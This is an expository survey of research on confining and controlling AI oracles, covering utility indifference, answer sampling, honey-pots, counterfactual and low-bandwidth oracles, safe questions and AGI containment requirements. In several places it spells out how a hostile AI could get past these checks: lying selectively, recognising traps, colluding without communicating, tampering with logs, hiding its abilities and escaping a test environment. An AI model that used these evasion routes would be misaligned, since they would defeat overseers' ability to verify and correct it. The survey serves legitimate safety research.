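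Let u be the oracle's original utility function, and let X be a chance event that decides whether the charge goes off. The designers replace u with a new function v:

- If the charge does not go off, v = u.
- If the charge goes off, v = u + (the average u expected without an explosion) − (the average u expected with one).

Suppose the oracle expects 10 units of utility if it survives and none if it is destroyed. The correction adds 10 units if the charge explodes, so both outcomes are worth 10 and the oracle gains nothing by disabling the charge. If disabling it takes any effort, the oracle is better off leaving it alone. The designers do not have to deceive the oracle. It can know exactly how likely the explosion is, because the method changes only how much it values each outcome.

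The same method can make the oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads its answer. The designers set up a machine that has a small chance of erasing the answer before anyone sees it, and then apply the correction to that event. The oracle no longer gains anything from the answer's effects on people, so it has no reason to make the answer persuasive.

Calculated indifference only works on an AI with an explicit utility function that people can edit, and an AI trained by feedback may not have one. Each correction covers one event, so designers must identify every event that matters. An oracle that is indifferent to the explosives will not sabotage them, but it has no reason to keep them working either, and may damage them while doing something else. Indifference to who reads its answers removes the oracle's bad motive for choosing an answer, but the oracle will not try to make its answers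 useful unless something else rewards it for doing so.

### Testing an oracle that may lie

The remaining methods are meant to detect misbehavior by the oracle so that its operators can shut it down. The risk of being caught also gives the oracle a motive to behave.

One way to check an oracle is to verify a random sample of its answers. Armstrong proposed asking only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and exhaustively checking perhaps a thousand of the answers. The checkers must choose the sample after the oracle has replied, because if it can tell which questions are tests, it can answer those truthfully and lie on the others.

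Suppose the oracle has answered a million questions and the checkers draw 1,000 answers at random. If a fraction p of all answers is false, the probability that the checkers find nothing wrong is about (1 − p)^1000. When 0.3% of the answers are false, this probability is about 5%, so finding nothing wrong is good evidence that the error rate is below 0.3%. This holds however many questions the oracle has answered, so the method takes little work. But an error rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 false answers in the million.

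Now suppose only 10 of the million answers are false. The same 1,000 checks will miss all of them about 99% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the checkers would need to check roughly 260,000 answers.

This kind of sampling works well when errors occur at random and none does much harm, as with many ordinary products. A hostile oracle, however, would choose when to lie. It could tell the truth for years and then give one false answer about the safety of a vaccine, or about whether to release it. If the keepers checked 1,000 answers in every million, that lie would have a 99.9% chance of going unchecked. Sampling limits how often the oracle gives false answers, but not how much harm a single one can do. The keepers could check every important answer before acting on it, but then they would be doing much of the work they built the oracle to do. If they also asked questions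 too hard for people to solve, the oracle would know that nobody could check those answers.

Another check is the honey-pot, something tempting that is placed where the oracle has been ordered not to go, such as extra computing power or the answer to a problem it is working on. Taking the bait shows that the oracle is disobedient, but leaving it alone doesn't prove obedience, because the oracle may have recognised the trap. Armstrong considered honey-pots important for detecting betrayal early in development but nearly useless against a superintelligence. He compared them to the apple in the Garden of Eden, a worthwhile test only because Adam and Eve were not smarter than God.

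Developers could also put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate. A question may have one true answer and many false ones, so oracles that lie would have to choose the same lie to agree. If two oracles each picked at random from a hundred plausible lies, they would agree only 1% of the time. Armstrong therefore wanted the oracles to be quite different, with motives that the others did not know. This was a rare case in which he thought it useful to restrict what oracles learned. However, real liars would not pick at random. They might all choose the lie that their users already half believe, or one that would help any AI escape.

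Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) later described in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* how oracles could collude without communicating. In their example, people consider only short messages safe, so they split one long answer between two oracles. Each oracle supplies half of a dangerous message, and each half is harmless alone. If nobody can verify the first half until the second arrives, both oracles can gain by completing the message. People can prevent this by checking the first oracle's answer, rewarding that oracle and shutting it down before starting the second, but only if they can verify each part separately.

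Overall, Armstrong judged checks "probably too uncertain to rely on". Random sampling deserves a slightly better verdict because it can show that an oracle is not careless, although it cannot show that the oracle is loyal.

### Moral costs of confinement

The Oxford researchers recognised that an oracle might be able to suffer, in which case methods that protect people could still wrong the oracle. Its keepers would be holding it in solitary confinement, perhaps surrounded by explosives, although it had done nothing wrong. Several of the control methods would add to the harm. Resetting the oracle after every answer might amount to killing it repeatedly, or at least to repeatedly destroying its memories, and comparing several oracles would mean confining more of them. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine suffers, and the oracle's own testimony would be poor evidence, since it could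 plead for mercy simply to get out.

The oracle could also harm people it simulates inside the box. To predict how people will respond to a policy, it might simulate them, and a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be conscious. That person could suffer during the simulation and die when it ends. Answering a single question about a war could involve millions of such people. Bostrom's 2014 book calls this "mind crime".

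Physical isolation does not protect simulated people, because the harm happens inside the machine, and people outside may never learn of it. A rule against simulating people would need a definition of a person, which is at least as hard to write as a definition of "staying in the box". Keepers could avoid questions about human behaviour, but those include many of the questions governments and companies would most like to ask. A partial remedy is to store the state of the oracle and its simulations instead of deleting them, so that someone could revive them later. This might turn some deaths into interruptions, but it would not undo any suffering.

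### A discouraging exercise and a recommendation

Armstrong calls the survey a "generally discouraging exercise", in which the methods other than physical ones proved "variously insufficient, problematic, or even downright dangerous". He also finds strong grounds for directing research on highly intelligent AI towards oracles. The two conclusions are compatible because an oracle can fall short of being safe and still be safer than an unconfined AI.

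One reason for the recommendation is that imperfect precautions still help. Armstrong considered the objection that a superintelligence will talk its way out of any box, so people should try to stop anyone from building one. He replied that the world was unlikely to give up AI research or accept the severe controls that prevention would need. Campaigning for prevention might have a tiny effect, but a good box would definitely remove the physical routes of escape. Boxing also makes other methods possible, because developers cannot sample the answers of an AI that acts on its own, or reset an AI they cannot locate.

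Armstrong also argued that a safe oracle is easier to define than a safe free AI. Libertarians, communists, religious groups and environmentalists would each give a free AI different values, and each would have to describe those values in full. But they would all want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. Armstrong wrote that "the difference between Hitler and Gandhi" does not matter for a safe oracle. He estimated that leaving out such values makes the task many orders of magnitude easier, though he asked readers not to take the estimate too literally.

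This argument is convincing for containment but weaker for accuracy. All these groups could accept the same definition of a box, but they would disagree on what a short answer about a new tax should include, because a libertarian and a communist consider different effects important. The definition of a good answer therefore still depends on some human values. For narrow questions with a measurable result, such as the strength of an alloy, this disagreement disappears and the argument holds.

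The chapter's abstract goes further and calls oracles "strictly safer than general AIs". This is plausible if people are equally cautious with the same AI inside and outside a box, but they may not be. A government that would never let a superintelligence run its economy might follow an oracle's advice on every decision, which could have much the same result. A developer might also build an AI that would have seemed too dangerous without the box. Neither possibility refutes the recommendation, but the comparison leaves out the human behavior that both depend on.

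Armstrong blamed the poor results partly on neglect. Control methods in other fields had been extensively analyzed or refined through long practice, but those in AI safety had not, so he expected relatively little effort to produce a lot of progress. He also thought even a list of failed approaches was valuable, because it would counter "dismissive optimism" and might slow down dangerous research. He ended by saying only that creating superhuman AI "may turn out to be potentially survivable".

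### From containing the oracle to changing its incentives

Armstrong's later work followed his advice to concentrate on motivation. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) adapted indifference to AIs that are still learning their values. Such an AI has a reason to manipulate its teachers into giving it values that are easy to satisfy. Under his method, when people replace the AI's goal, it receives a correction equal to what it expected to achieve under the old goal minus what it expects to achieve under the new one, so it gains nothing by resisting or encouraging the change.

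Armstrong's slides for his 2016 talk *AI safety*, subtitled "a box of tricks", present the boxed oracle as one of nine "solutions" (his quotation marks) to the problem of an AI that is effective at unfriendly goals, and list flaws in them. He gave the talk at the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, which MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held in Berkeley from May 27 to June 17. Armstrong warned that for oracles "Lying is default!", because an AI with goals of its own will choose whichever answer serves them. He therefore considered which questions are safe to ask and how to reward the answers.

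Two of the tricks rework older forms of capability control. One gives the AI preferences only about a virtual world. The AI pursues a goal inside that world as long as it remains as built, but if anything extends or alters it, the AI's goal becomes to shut down. In the earlier proposal, a simulation had to fool the AI or contain it. Here the AI can know that an outside world exists, because it has no preferences about that world. According to the slides, the remaining challenge is to find a goal and a virtual world that are both safe and useful.

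The other method penalises side effects. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) pointed out that an AI could meet a goal such as filtering spam by shutting down the internet. In the slides, a penalty R is subtracted from the AI's utility, where R measures how different the world is likely to be if people switch the AI on instead of leaving it off. A large enough penalty would rule out shutting down the internet, but also discourage the AI from producing a cure for cancer. In one version, the penalty therefore excludes effects that come from the AI's authorised answer. This makes the AI useful again, but the penalty no longer guards against harm done through the answer.

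The slides also give the oracle a reason to answer well, which indifference to readers had not provided. The oracle gives a number M as its estimate of a positive quantity U, and receives a reward of 2MU − M² only in the event E that its answer is erased unread. If it expects U to be 10, an answer of 10 earns an average of 200 − 100 = 100, while an answer of 8 or 12 earns only 96. The best answer is always the oracle's honest expectation of U, on the assumption that nobody reads the answer.

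Armstrong and O'Rourke developed this into the "counterfactual Oracle". They assumed the worst case, in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle would try to escape and could give at least one answer that would free it. Usually, people read the oracle's answer only after it has shut down with no reward. Occasionally, an "erasure" hides the answer from people, and an automatic system later checks it against what happened in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Persuading people earns the oracle nothing, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. It does not know in advance whether an erasure will occur, so it gives its best prediction every time.

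They illustrated the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if nobody saw its prediction. If people saw it, investors and customers reacted, and the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 if nobody saw its prediction therefore earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for unseen predictions but not for published ones. For that company, only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true once published, and the network's training did not reward finding it.

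The experiment illustrates the drawbacks of the design but does not test its safety, since a network that small could not manipulate anyone. For some questions the drawbacks are minor, and the design may even be an advantage. A health ministry, for example, needs exactly this kind of epidemic forecast, one that assumes nobody receives a warning. The drawbacks are serious for other questions, because an erasure must actually take place from time to time, and people then have to manage without the answer. To learn whether a medical treatment works, they must still run the trial after the oracle's answer has been erased. The oracle also learns only from erasures, so with a 1% chance of erasure it needs about 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000 of them.

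People must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure has hidden the first oracle's answer. If the first oracle expects them to ask, its forecast will describe a world in which they read the second oracle's answer instead of a world without oracles.

The safety argument requires that the oracle care only about the current question, that nobody, including the oracle, be able to tamper with the automatic judge, and that erased answers stay erased. The design relies mainly on the reward for safety, but it still needs a box that prevents leaks. If the oracle could send out a copy of an erased answer through a covert channel, someone might read it while the reward was still at stake, and the oracle would again have a reason to write something persuasive.

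## Limiting how much a contained AI may say

The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to write something persuasive. An older proposal instead restricts the AI to answering "yes" or "no", so it cannot argue, flatter, threaten or supply a blueprint with a hidden flaw. In Yudkowsky's AI-box games, by contrast, the AI player could type anything.

### The argument from few bits

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. The argument that a few bits leave no room for manipulation has four premises:

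1. The AI affects people only through its official answers.
2. Manipulating somebody takes a message of some minimum length, K bits.
3. People can estimate K well enough to keep every answer shorter.
4. Short answers remain harmless when people put them together.

If all four are true, the AI cannot manipulate anyone, however intelligent it is. A superintelligence that can only answer "yes" or "no" has the same two options as a simple program, although it may choose between them far more cleverly.

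Twenty yes/no answers carry at most 20 bits, because they can form only 2^20, or 1,048,576, different sequences. Five random letters carry more, since there are nearly 12 million ways to choose them. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered an oracle with three permitted answers: "yes", "no" and "undetermined". The third answer is useful because some questions have no clear answer, and an oracle without it would have to mislead. But it also lets the oracle convey more information, since twenty three-way answers can form 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, sequences (31.7 bits), more than 3,000 times as many as twenty yes/no answers.

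The first premise depends on the rest of the container. Operators must either count everything the AI controls as part of its message, including how long it takes to reply, or fix those things in advance. Isolation and encryption help with this.

The second premise is much weaker. It may well take a long message to talk somebody into an action they oppose, such as releasing the AI, but it takes very little to tip somebody who is undecided. In April 1775, American colonists arranged to hang one lantern in a Boston church steeple if British troops were leaving by land and two if they were crossing the water. This one-bit signal was enough because the people watching had already agreed what it meant. Similarly, when an operator asks an oracle "Is this reactor safe to restart?", the question gives the answer its meaning. If the operator trusts the oracle, they will restart a dangerous reactor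 after a single false "yes". The AI will have steered them through the content of its answer, without a hidden message or persuasive language.

This also undermines the third premise. There is no single K for people to estimate, because the length of a dangerous message depends on the question, who reads the answer and what they are ready to do. K might be thousands of bits for a question about prime numbers and one bit for the question about the reactor.

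The fourth premise fails once people ask enough questions. Anyone can get a long answer from a yes/no oracle by asking for one bit at a time, starting with "Is the first bit of the program 1?" A one-kilobyte program takes about 8,000 questions. The yes/no rule only slows the work down, whether the user is a criminal who wants a weapon or an honest engineer who wants a better battery. Useful questions often need many answers, so ordinary users as well as malicious ones would press to ask more yes/no questions.

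One response is throttling, which limits how fast the AI may answer. A slow rate gives people time to check each answer before they ask for the next. But an oracle that gives one bit a day will have given 3,650 bits after ten years, so throttling without an overall limit only postpones the problem. Turchin (2021) modelled confinement on the several levels of defence in a nuclear power plant. He expected confinement to fail eventually and concluded that people should use a full AGI only a limited number of times. This caps the total, but it means giving up a working machine.

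### Safe questions and shuffled answers

Yampolskiy divided communication with a confined AI into levels, from free conversation to complete isolation. The levels in between restrict the AI's inputs, outputs, or both. He warned that open-ended questions create opportunities for social engineering, so he proposed "safe questions" with restricted answers. A question is safe if people could find the answer without help from a superintelligence.

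Yampolskiy's example is a scientist with two possible cures for cancer. Each would take about three years to develop and test, and the scientist thinks they are equally likely to work. If the scientist tries the wrong one first, the cure still arrives, but three years later. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. Yampolskiy considered this safe because both answers are equally likely to be correct, a person could have answered without the AI, and a one-bit answer leaves little room to hide anything else. A group of experts would review each question before anyone asked it. Unintelligent programs that cannot release the AI would handle all contact with it.

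A hostile AI could slow the research on average, although Yampolskiy says the AI's help could only speed it up. A scientist who chooses at random waits either three or six years, which is 4.5 on average. An honest AI that knows the answer reduces the wait to three years, and a hostile one raises it to six. The hostile AI therefore adds an average of a year and a half compared with choosing at random, and for a cancer cure that delay means many deaths. The rule is still valuable because it guarantees a result no worse than the scientist could have reached through bad luck alone.

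That guarantee weakens over a series of questions. Suppose each of 20 research choices has one harmless option and one that does slight damage only the AI can foresee, and that the damage is catastrophic only if the harmful option is chosen all 20 times. People choosing at random would reach the catastrophe once in 1,048,576 tries, but a hostile AI could reach it every time. Each question would still pass the experts' review, since people could have made either choice without help.

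Safe questions are also hard to find. Experts can rarely show that two answers are equally likely, and if they knew enough to rule out every surprise, they would need the AI less. The rule excludes any problem that people could not solve themselves, so the AI can only save time, and developers would give up most of what a superintelligence could offer. Limits this tight belong to heavy containment, the grade that Babcock and colleagues regarded as the most burdensome for developers.

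This drawback gives people a reason to loosen the rule. Suppose the AI answers 50 safe questions in a row correctly. Somebody will propose a question that is slightly less safe, then one with four permitted answers, then one with a sentence of explanation. The AI can bring this about without asking, just by answering correctly, and a hostile AI that can plan ahead would do so for as long as that served its purpose. People can be persuaded to change what the unintelligent programs allow, even though the programs themselves can't be persuaded.

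Yampolskiy added a precaution against messages spread across many answers. The operators shuffle the yes/no answers, so the AI does not control the order in which people see them. Someone who saw 20 shuffled answers without the questions would learn only how many were "yes". There are 21 possible totals, so the answers could carry at most 4.4 bits instead of 20.

However, nobody can use an answer without knowing which question it belongs to. Once the operators match them up again, the scientist learns which cure to test, and the answer has its full effect. Shuffling can disrupt a message that depends on the order of the answers, but it doesn't prevent harm from their content. Yampolskiy believed that his communication protocol was "verifiably secure against information leaking" even if the AI knew every detail of it. That may be achievable for hidden messages, but a false answer to the reactor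 question could do harm without containing one.

Safe questions nevertheless became an established part of the confinement literature. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) included them in its survey of proposals.

### Two oracles in mathematical form

Armstrong and O'Rourke gave mathematical versions of both approaches, removing the AI's motive and removing its means. In their worst-case model, an ordinary oracle always chooses e, the output that would free it, because e earns the maximum reward. A design that is safe under that assumption should also be safe with a weaker oracle.

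The counterfactual oracle has no use for e, because it earns a reward only when an erasure hides its answer from people. In symbols, the reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

F is the quantity that people ask about, such as a share price in three months, and o is the oracle's answer. I_E equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest average score to an oracle that reports its true expectation of F.

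Any curve g that bends upwards everywhere yields such a rule:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o)

where g′(o) is the slope of the curve at o. To see why it works, draw the straight line that touches the curve at o. The oracle's average score is the height of that line above the point where F equals its true expectation. The line lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so the oracle does best by making it touch at exactly that point, which means answering honestly. If g(x) = x², the rule becomes 2Fo − o², the same reward that Armstrong had given in his 2016 slides. The factor I_E makes the honest answer the expected value of F given an erasure, not the value to expect once people have read the answer.

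The same method works for questions about probability. Suppose a ministry asks which kind of harvest is most likely, and how likely it is. The oracle assigns a 20% chance to a poor harvest, 50% to an average one and 30% to a good one. With g(x) = x², an honestly reported probability earns an expected score equal to its square, so the three answers have expected scores of 0.04, 0.25 and 0.09. The oracle does best by naming the average harvest and giving 50%. People can also ask many questions at once and add up the scores, because the design doesn't limit the length of the answer.

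Letting the oracle write unlimited text is risky if the design's assumption about its motives is wrong. The mathematics applies to an oracle that tries to maximize R and is indifferent to anything that happens after the current question, a property researchers now call myopia. Defining R does not produce such an oracle. A system trained on this reward might learn a different goal that earned the same scores during training. If that goal concerned the outside world, the oracle would have a reason to use its answers to influence its readers.

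The low-bandwidth oracle limits the damage in that case. It must choose from a fixed list L of answers that people know or strongly suspect to be safe, so it cannot select the dangerous output e, even though e still exists. One way to build the list is to estimate K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permit only shorter messages, so this version has the same weaknesses as the second and third premises. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no", and the oracle answers a single question.

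People always read this oracle's answer, and they reward it for what happens next. In one example, L is a list of companies and the question is whose shares will do best over the coming week. The reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the final rank of the company that the oracle named. With 11 companies, naming the best performer earns 1, naming the sixth earns 0.5 and naming the worst earns 0.

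The difficulty is that investors may buy the shares the oracle names. Suppose that without any prediction company A would gain 5%, B 4% and C 3%. If being named adds half a percentage point, A is the only answer that earns the full reward. If being named adds three points, the oracle can name any of the three and be right: C, for instance, would rise by 6% and finish first. The oracle would be choosing the winner instead of predicting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommended questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. If ∅ stands for a blank answer, the condition is

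argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

where E( ) now means an expected value and argmax picks out the answer o′ on the list with the highest one. The first version of the share question meets the condition and the second does not. People who want to use the condition must already know roughly how strongly an answer will affect the world, and they will know this better for share prices than for a new technology.

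Some questions have no obvious measure of success. If people ask which of several research projects to fund and then fund only that one, they have nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested also funding a project picked at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. People can judge the results subjectively, which makes the oracle useful for a wide range of questions but brings back a problem with human feedback, since the oracle is rewarded for impressing its judges. A short list of possible answers gives it few ways to impress them, although it might still choose a project whose results look better than they are.

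The low-bandwidth oracle must also maximize only its current reward. If it tried to maximize later rewards too, it could spread a dangerous message over several answers. Two colluding oracles create the same risk, since their 5-bit answers can form 1,024 pairs that nobody has checked.

Both designs guard against the oracle's escape, which their designers treated as the danger. But a false answer about a reactor or a vaccine can be disastrous even if the oracle stays in its box. The counterfactual oracle handles this danger better if its assumptions hold, because it gets no reward from harm done by an answer that people read. The low-bandwidth oracle loses its reward only if people discover the mistake before they score the answer, so it has little reason to avoid harm that appears years later. A cautious designer could combine the two by making the reward depend on erasures and limiting the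 oracle to a short list of permitted answers.

### Why a limit on leaks does not limit harm

Schroeder de Witt (2026) argued in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that leaking fewer bits does not necessarily do less harm when the sender is strategic, meaning able to reason about what its message will achieve. The argument starts from Lampson's confinement problem, in which a service may pass a customer's confidential data to the service's owner through the bill.

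A customer who cannot inspect the billing program, and can only check that the bill looks plausible, can still calculate an upper limit on the leak by multiplying the capacity of each message by the number of messages. This limit is reassuring if the service is an ordinary program. A one-bit leak from a million-bit medical record will probably reveal something trivial, because nothing in the program favors one part of the record over another.

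A strategic service would choose the most damaging bit, such as whether the customer has a particular diagnosis, is likely to default on a loan or belongs to a protected category. The service and its owner must both understand which fact the bit refers to, but they may not have to arrange this in advance. People who must coordinate without talking often settle on an option that stands out to all of them, which game theorists call a Schelling point. If one fact about the customer is plainly the most valuable, both parties can work out that the message is about that fact, and the service only has to send "yes" or "no".

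The limit on the leak is still correct, but it no longer says how much harm the leak can do. Schroeder de Witt gave three conditions and argued that the older inference, from a small leak to small harm, needs at least one of them:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver share too little knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the information in the most harmful fact available to them.

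The third condition is easy to meet when doing harm takes many bits, but very hard when a single fact is enough. A 256-bit encryption key remains secure after one bit leaks, because an attacker still has 2^255 possible keys to try. A yes/no fact, however, contains at most one bit, and less if one answer is much more likely. Whether someone has a disease that affects 1% of people is only about 0.08 bits of information.

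Even the third condition, taken literally, is too lenient. If noise reverses a yes/no signal 11% of the time, the signal's capacity is about half a bit. That meets the condition, because a yes/no fact with even odds contains a full bit. Yet the receiver would still learn the fact correctly 89% of the time. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt used a stricter standard, under which the channel must carry almost no information about the harmful fact. A customer would need this stricter standard, which amounts to removing the channel rather than narrowing it.

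Some bits matter more than others, and, as Schroeder de Witt acknowledged, researchers who measure information flow had already weighed leaks by their value to an adversary. But they specified that value in advance, whereas strategic agents can choose which fact to send, and more capable agents can choose better. More capable monitors help an overseer too, but Schroeder de Witt expected them mainly to find and narrow channels, and his argument calls that kind of protection into question.

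The note concerns two AI agents that cooperate against a customer, so it applies only partly to an oracle and a human operator. The operator is not an accomplice and shares no secret understanding with the AI, but the operator's question supplies the shared understanding that the second condition is meant to rule out. When somebody asks whether a reactor is safe to restart, both sides know what the one-bit answer refers to and how much depends on it. The operator can still distrust the answer, which the service's owner would have no reason to do, and this is an advantage for as long as the distrust lasts.

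In an appendix, Schroeder de Witt placed Yampolskiy's 2012 paper among earlier extensions of Lampson's problem that restrict the capabilities and information flows of a single agent. The appendix notes that this work did not consider several learned agents that must coordinate, or how their coordination affects the link between a small leak and the worst possible harm. This is accurate, but it overlooks the most useful part of Yampolskiy's safe questions, which is the requirement that either answer be tolerable. Yampolskiy also limited the length of the answer, but the tolerability requirement restricts harm directly. For a single question, it protects people even from a strategic AI, as long as the experts have understood the consequences of both answers. For a list of 20 questions, the experts would have to make sure that people could tolerate even the worst of the 1,048,576 possible sequences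 of answers.

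## Containers for testing an AI of unknown ability

Safe questions and shuffled answers suit a machine that people already believe to be a superintelligence, but the people who build the first AGI may not know what they have. James Babcock of Cornell University, János Kramár of the University of Montreal and Yampolskiy started from this possibility in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). They expected the first human-level system to be an experiment with some bugs, and thought it might surprise a team that was working on something narrower and had probably taken no special precautions.

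The three researchers therefore gave the container a more limited purpose than Yampolskiy's 2012 protocol, which assumed that people would keep a superintelligence confined and go on using it. The new container only had to let researchers test an AI safely and trust the results, even without knowing its abilities or motives. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues agreed with critics such as Vinge that containment "is not a long-term solution for AI safety", and saw it as a tool for developing AGIs that would not need it. Such an AGI would learn what people value and act on it (value learning), and would help its makers find and fix its bugs, or at least not resist them (corrigibility). Developers were very unlikely to get both properties right on the first try, so for some time they would be testing machines that might have neither.

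A container used for testing has to hold an AGI only until the researchers have learned enough, which is easier than holding it forever. But the tests also have to give accurate results, because researchers will release an AGI that fools them into thinking it is safe, even if the container never leaked.

### Why the test itself may be unsafe

The 2016 paper illustrates the danger with a hypothetical AGI, about as capable as one of the smartest humans, that researchers have trained only to get the highest possible score in the video game Super Mario Brothers. It begins by running and jumping, then explores everything else that affects the score, including programming errors in the game. To the AGI, these errors are as much a part of its world as electricity is of ours. Human players have already used such errors to skip levels and even to run their own code inside a Mario game, which lets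 them set the score to the largest number that fits in its four-byte field, 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647.

The AGI might be satisfied with that. However, some test software copies the score into a wider number format before passing it to the AI. If that format has eight bytes, the highest possible score is about four billion times larger, but the AGI can reach it only by getting out of the game and into the software running it. An AGI that did this would have broken out of two restricted environments and received an enormous reward each time. It would now be running on an ordinary server, where it might discover people, the internet and other copies of the game with low scores.

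The paper closes with the joke that nobody wants a Mario player to "forcefully emancipate all other games of Mario". That last step is the weakest, because an AGI rewarded for its own score has no reason to care about anyone else's. The earlier steps don't depend on it. They require only a goal that the AGI can serve better from outside the game and flaws that let it get there, so the AGI doesn't need to want freedom or bear people any ill will.

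Omohundro's drives would give an AGI reasons to tamper with its test environment. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy added that an AGI that knows about the test will probably want to pass it, even if it lacks the property the researchers are looking for. Testing is the main way to find out how capable an AGI is and what its goals are, so researchers would have to run the first test before they knew whether it was safe. A container solves this problem only if it can hold an AI much more intelligent than they expected.

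Some commentators had found it reassuring that people can always switch a computer off. The 2016 paper describes containment as the problem of making sure this remains true.

### Six requirements

The paper's model of a well-contained AGI is a series of pure, deterministic function calls. A calculation of this kind always gives the same output for the same input and changes nothing else in the world. Real computers depart from this ideal in many ways, and a container has to prevent the departures that matter:

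- It blocks unintended inputs and outputs, so that developers know exactly what the AGI interacts with. This covers the internet, covert channels and any information that survives from one test to the next.
- It protects logs and debugging information. When programmers inspect the AGI, they should see the computation that really took place and not what the AGI would like them to see.
- It supports reliable checks, including tripwires that shut the AGI down when something looks wrong. The AGI should be unable to remove them or examine them in detail.
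- It makes runs reproducible. Researchers can repeat a test with the same inputs and get the same result, because any randomness comes from a starting number that they have recorded.
- It allows a secure reset, which returns the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- It isolates tests from each other, so that experiments on the same hardware cannot communicate.

In slides for a 2016 talk, also titled *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock added that a container should run only the code developers want, where they want it.

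Reproducibility is useful because an AGI might behave better whenever it noticed that researchers were watching closely. A deterministic program must do the same thing again if it gets the same inputs, so researchers can attach extra instruments for a second run. As long as the instruments don't affect its inputs, the AGI cannot behave better because of them. This works for a sealed video game but not for an AI that browses live websites, since the websites will have changed by the second run.

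The first version of *The AGI Containment Problem*, from April 2016, required that the AGI have neither control over nor awareness of its logs. The published version, from July, requires only that it have no direct control over them. The weaker requirement is more realistic, because an AGI that knows anything about software development can guess that somebody keeps logs, but it also leaves the AGI free to act with those logs in mind.

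Cutting the network connection, or "airgapping", meets only part of the first requirement. A computer with no connection can still produce false records, disable its own checks or carry information from one test into the next. If an AGI can alter the log of an airgapped test for deception, it may appear perfectly honest, and the laboratory may connect the machine to the internet because of that result. Airgapping also makes developers' work harder, and they may create unintended connections to get around technical problems. Babcock's slides advise readers to expect that all AGI experiments will take place on network-connected computers "so developers can get work done". The likely compromise, according to the slides, is to configure routers to limit where messages to and from the AGI can go.

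The 2016 paper states that no available software met all the requirements. It judges that developers could build a secure container from existing techniques and a few new components.

Even a perfect container only enforces a policy on who may talk to the AGI. Developers have to choose that policy, and the right choice depends on how intelligent they think the AGI is. Above some level of intelligence, the paper advises against any two-way conversation with an untrusted AGI. At a still higher level, it advises handling even the AGI's log files with great care. In his slides, Babcock rates information as safer to look at when the AGI controls it less directly, or when the AGI produced it for a known purpose other than persuasion. He treats publishing an AGI's output as a much bigger risk than showing it to developers.

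### Light, medium and heavy containment

Competitive projects seemed unlikely to accept Yampolskiy's earlier measures, so in 2016 the three researchers asked whether less burdensome ones could still reduce the risk. They sorted containment mechanisms into three grades by how much they would burden developers.

| Grade | Cost to developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, like adopting a software library | Firewalls, software sandboxes, ordinary virtual machines |
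| Medium | Noticeable loss of performance or convenience | Specialised hardware, constant outside supervision with regular drills, keeping the AI from building up knowledge of its researchers between runs |
| Heavy | Severe loss of performance, convenience or usefulness | A few shuffled yes/no answers, running the whole AGI under homomorphic encryption |

The 2017 guidelines also define heavy containment as containment that people have strong theoretical reasons to think an AI cannot get around. The two definitions do not always match. One of the guidelines' examples of heavy containment, a data centre in a very inaccessible place, would be expensive but would prove nothing about what the AI inside can do. Cost is the more consistent basis for the grades.

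The case for lighter measures is that a container protects only the people who use it. Suppose ten teams would each suffer one escape without a container. If only one team adopts a heavy container that prevents 95% of escapes, it will prevent about one, whereas if nine teams adopt a light container that prevents half, it will prevent four or five. This reasoning holds when an escape does limited damage. If a single escape would be catastrophic, neither option is good enough, because each leaves at least one team without a container.

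Inconvenience can also make a container less secure. Babcock and colleagues worried about software that is usable "only up to a point", after which a frustrated researcher breaks something essential to get around a limitation. They expected this to happen mainly because of incompatibility with AI researchers' tools and "overly obnoxious configuration". A mechanism that is reliable and fast but doesn't work with popular tools counts as medium containment until somebody fixes the incompatibility. Engineers can therefore lower a mechanism's containment grade without weakening it, which was one reason to start early.

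According to the guidelines, AI research in 2016 seemed to need only light containment, and researchers seemed unlikely to adopt anything stronger. An AGI that had shown it could improve itself would need stronger containment. The guidelines predicted that responsible researchers would accept medium containment once they knew they might have a human-level AGI, if costs stayed within the same order of magnitude. In a competitive race, heavy measures would "likely be out of bounds", because anyone who used them would fall behind.

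If the first AGI comes as a surprise, it will appear in a laboratory that uses light containment at most. Under the guidelines, light containment should hold such an AGI until its makers notice what they have and can add stronger measures. This plan has a gap, because an AGI that wanted to stay in the weaker container would have a reason to hide its abilities.

### What the container's designers would have to work out

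Babcock and colleagues divided the problem into seven parts: threat modelling, the trade-off between security and usability, concrete mechanisms, sensitive information, human factors, tripwires and graceful degradation. They preferred to cover all seven briefly rather than study one closely and miss something in the others.

Threat modelling means working out what an opponent wants and can do. The guidelines assume that an AGI will have the drives Omohundro described, and note that even if it doesn't, the assumption sets an upper limit on how hard containment would be. They describe an AGI's abilities using Bostrom's six "cognitive superpowers": improving intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. If an AGI is very good at persuasion but poor at hacking, limiting conversation with it matters more than improving the virtual machine.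 The guidelines leave open how good an AGI of a given intelligence would be at finding security flaws, which a developer would need to know to choose between the grades.

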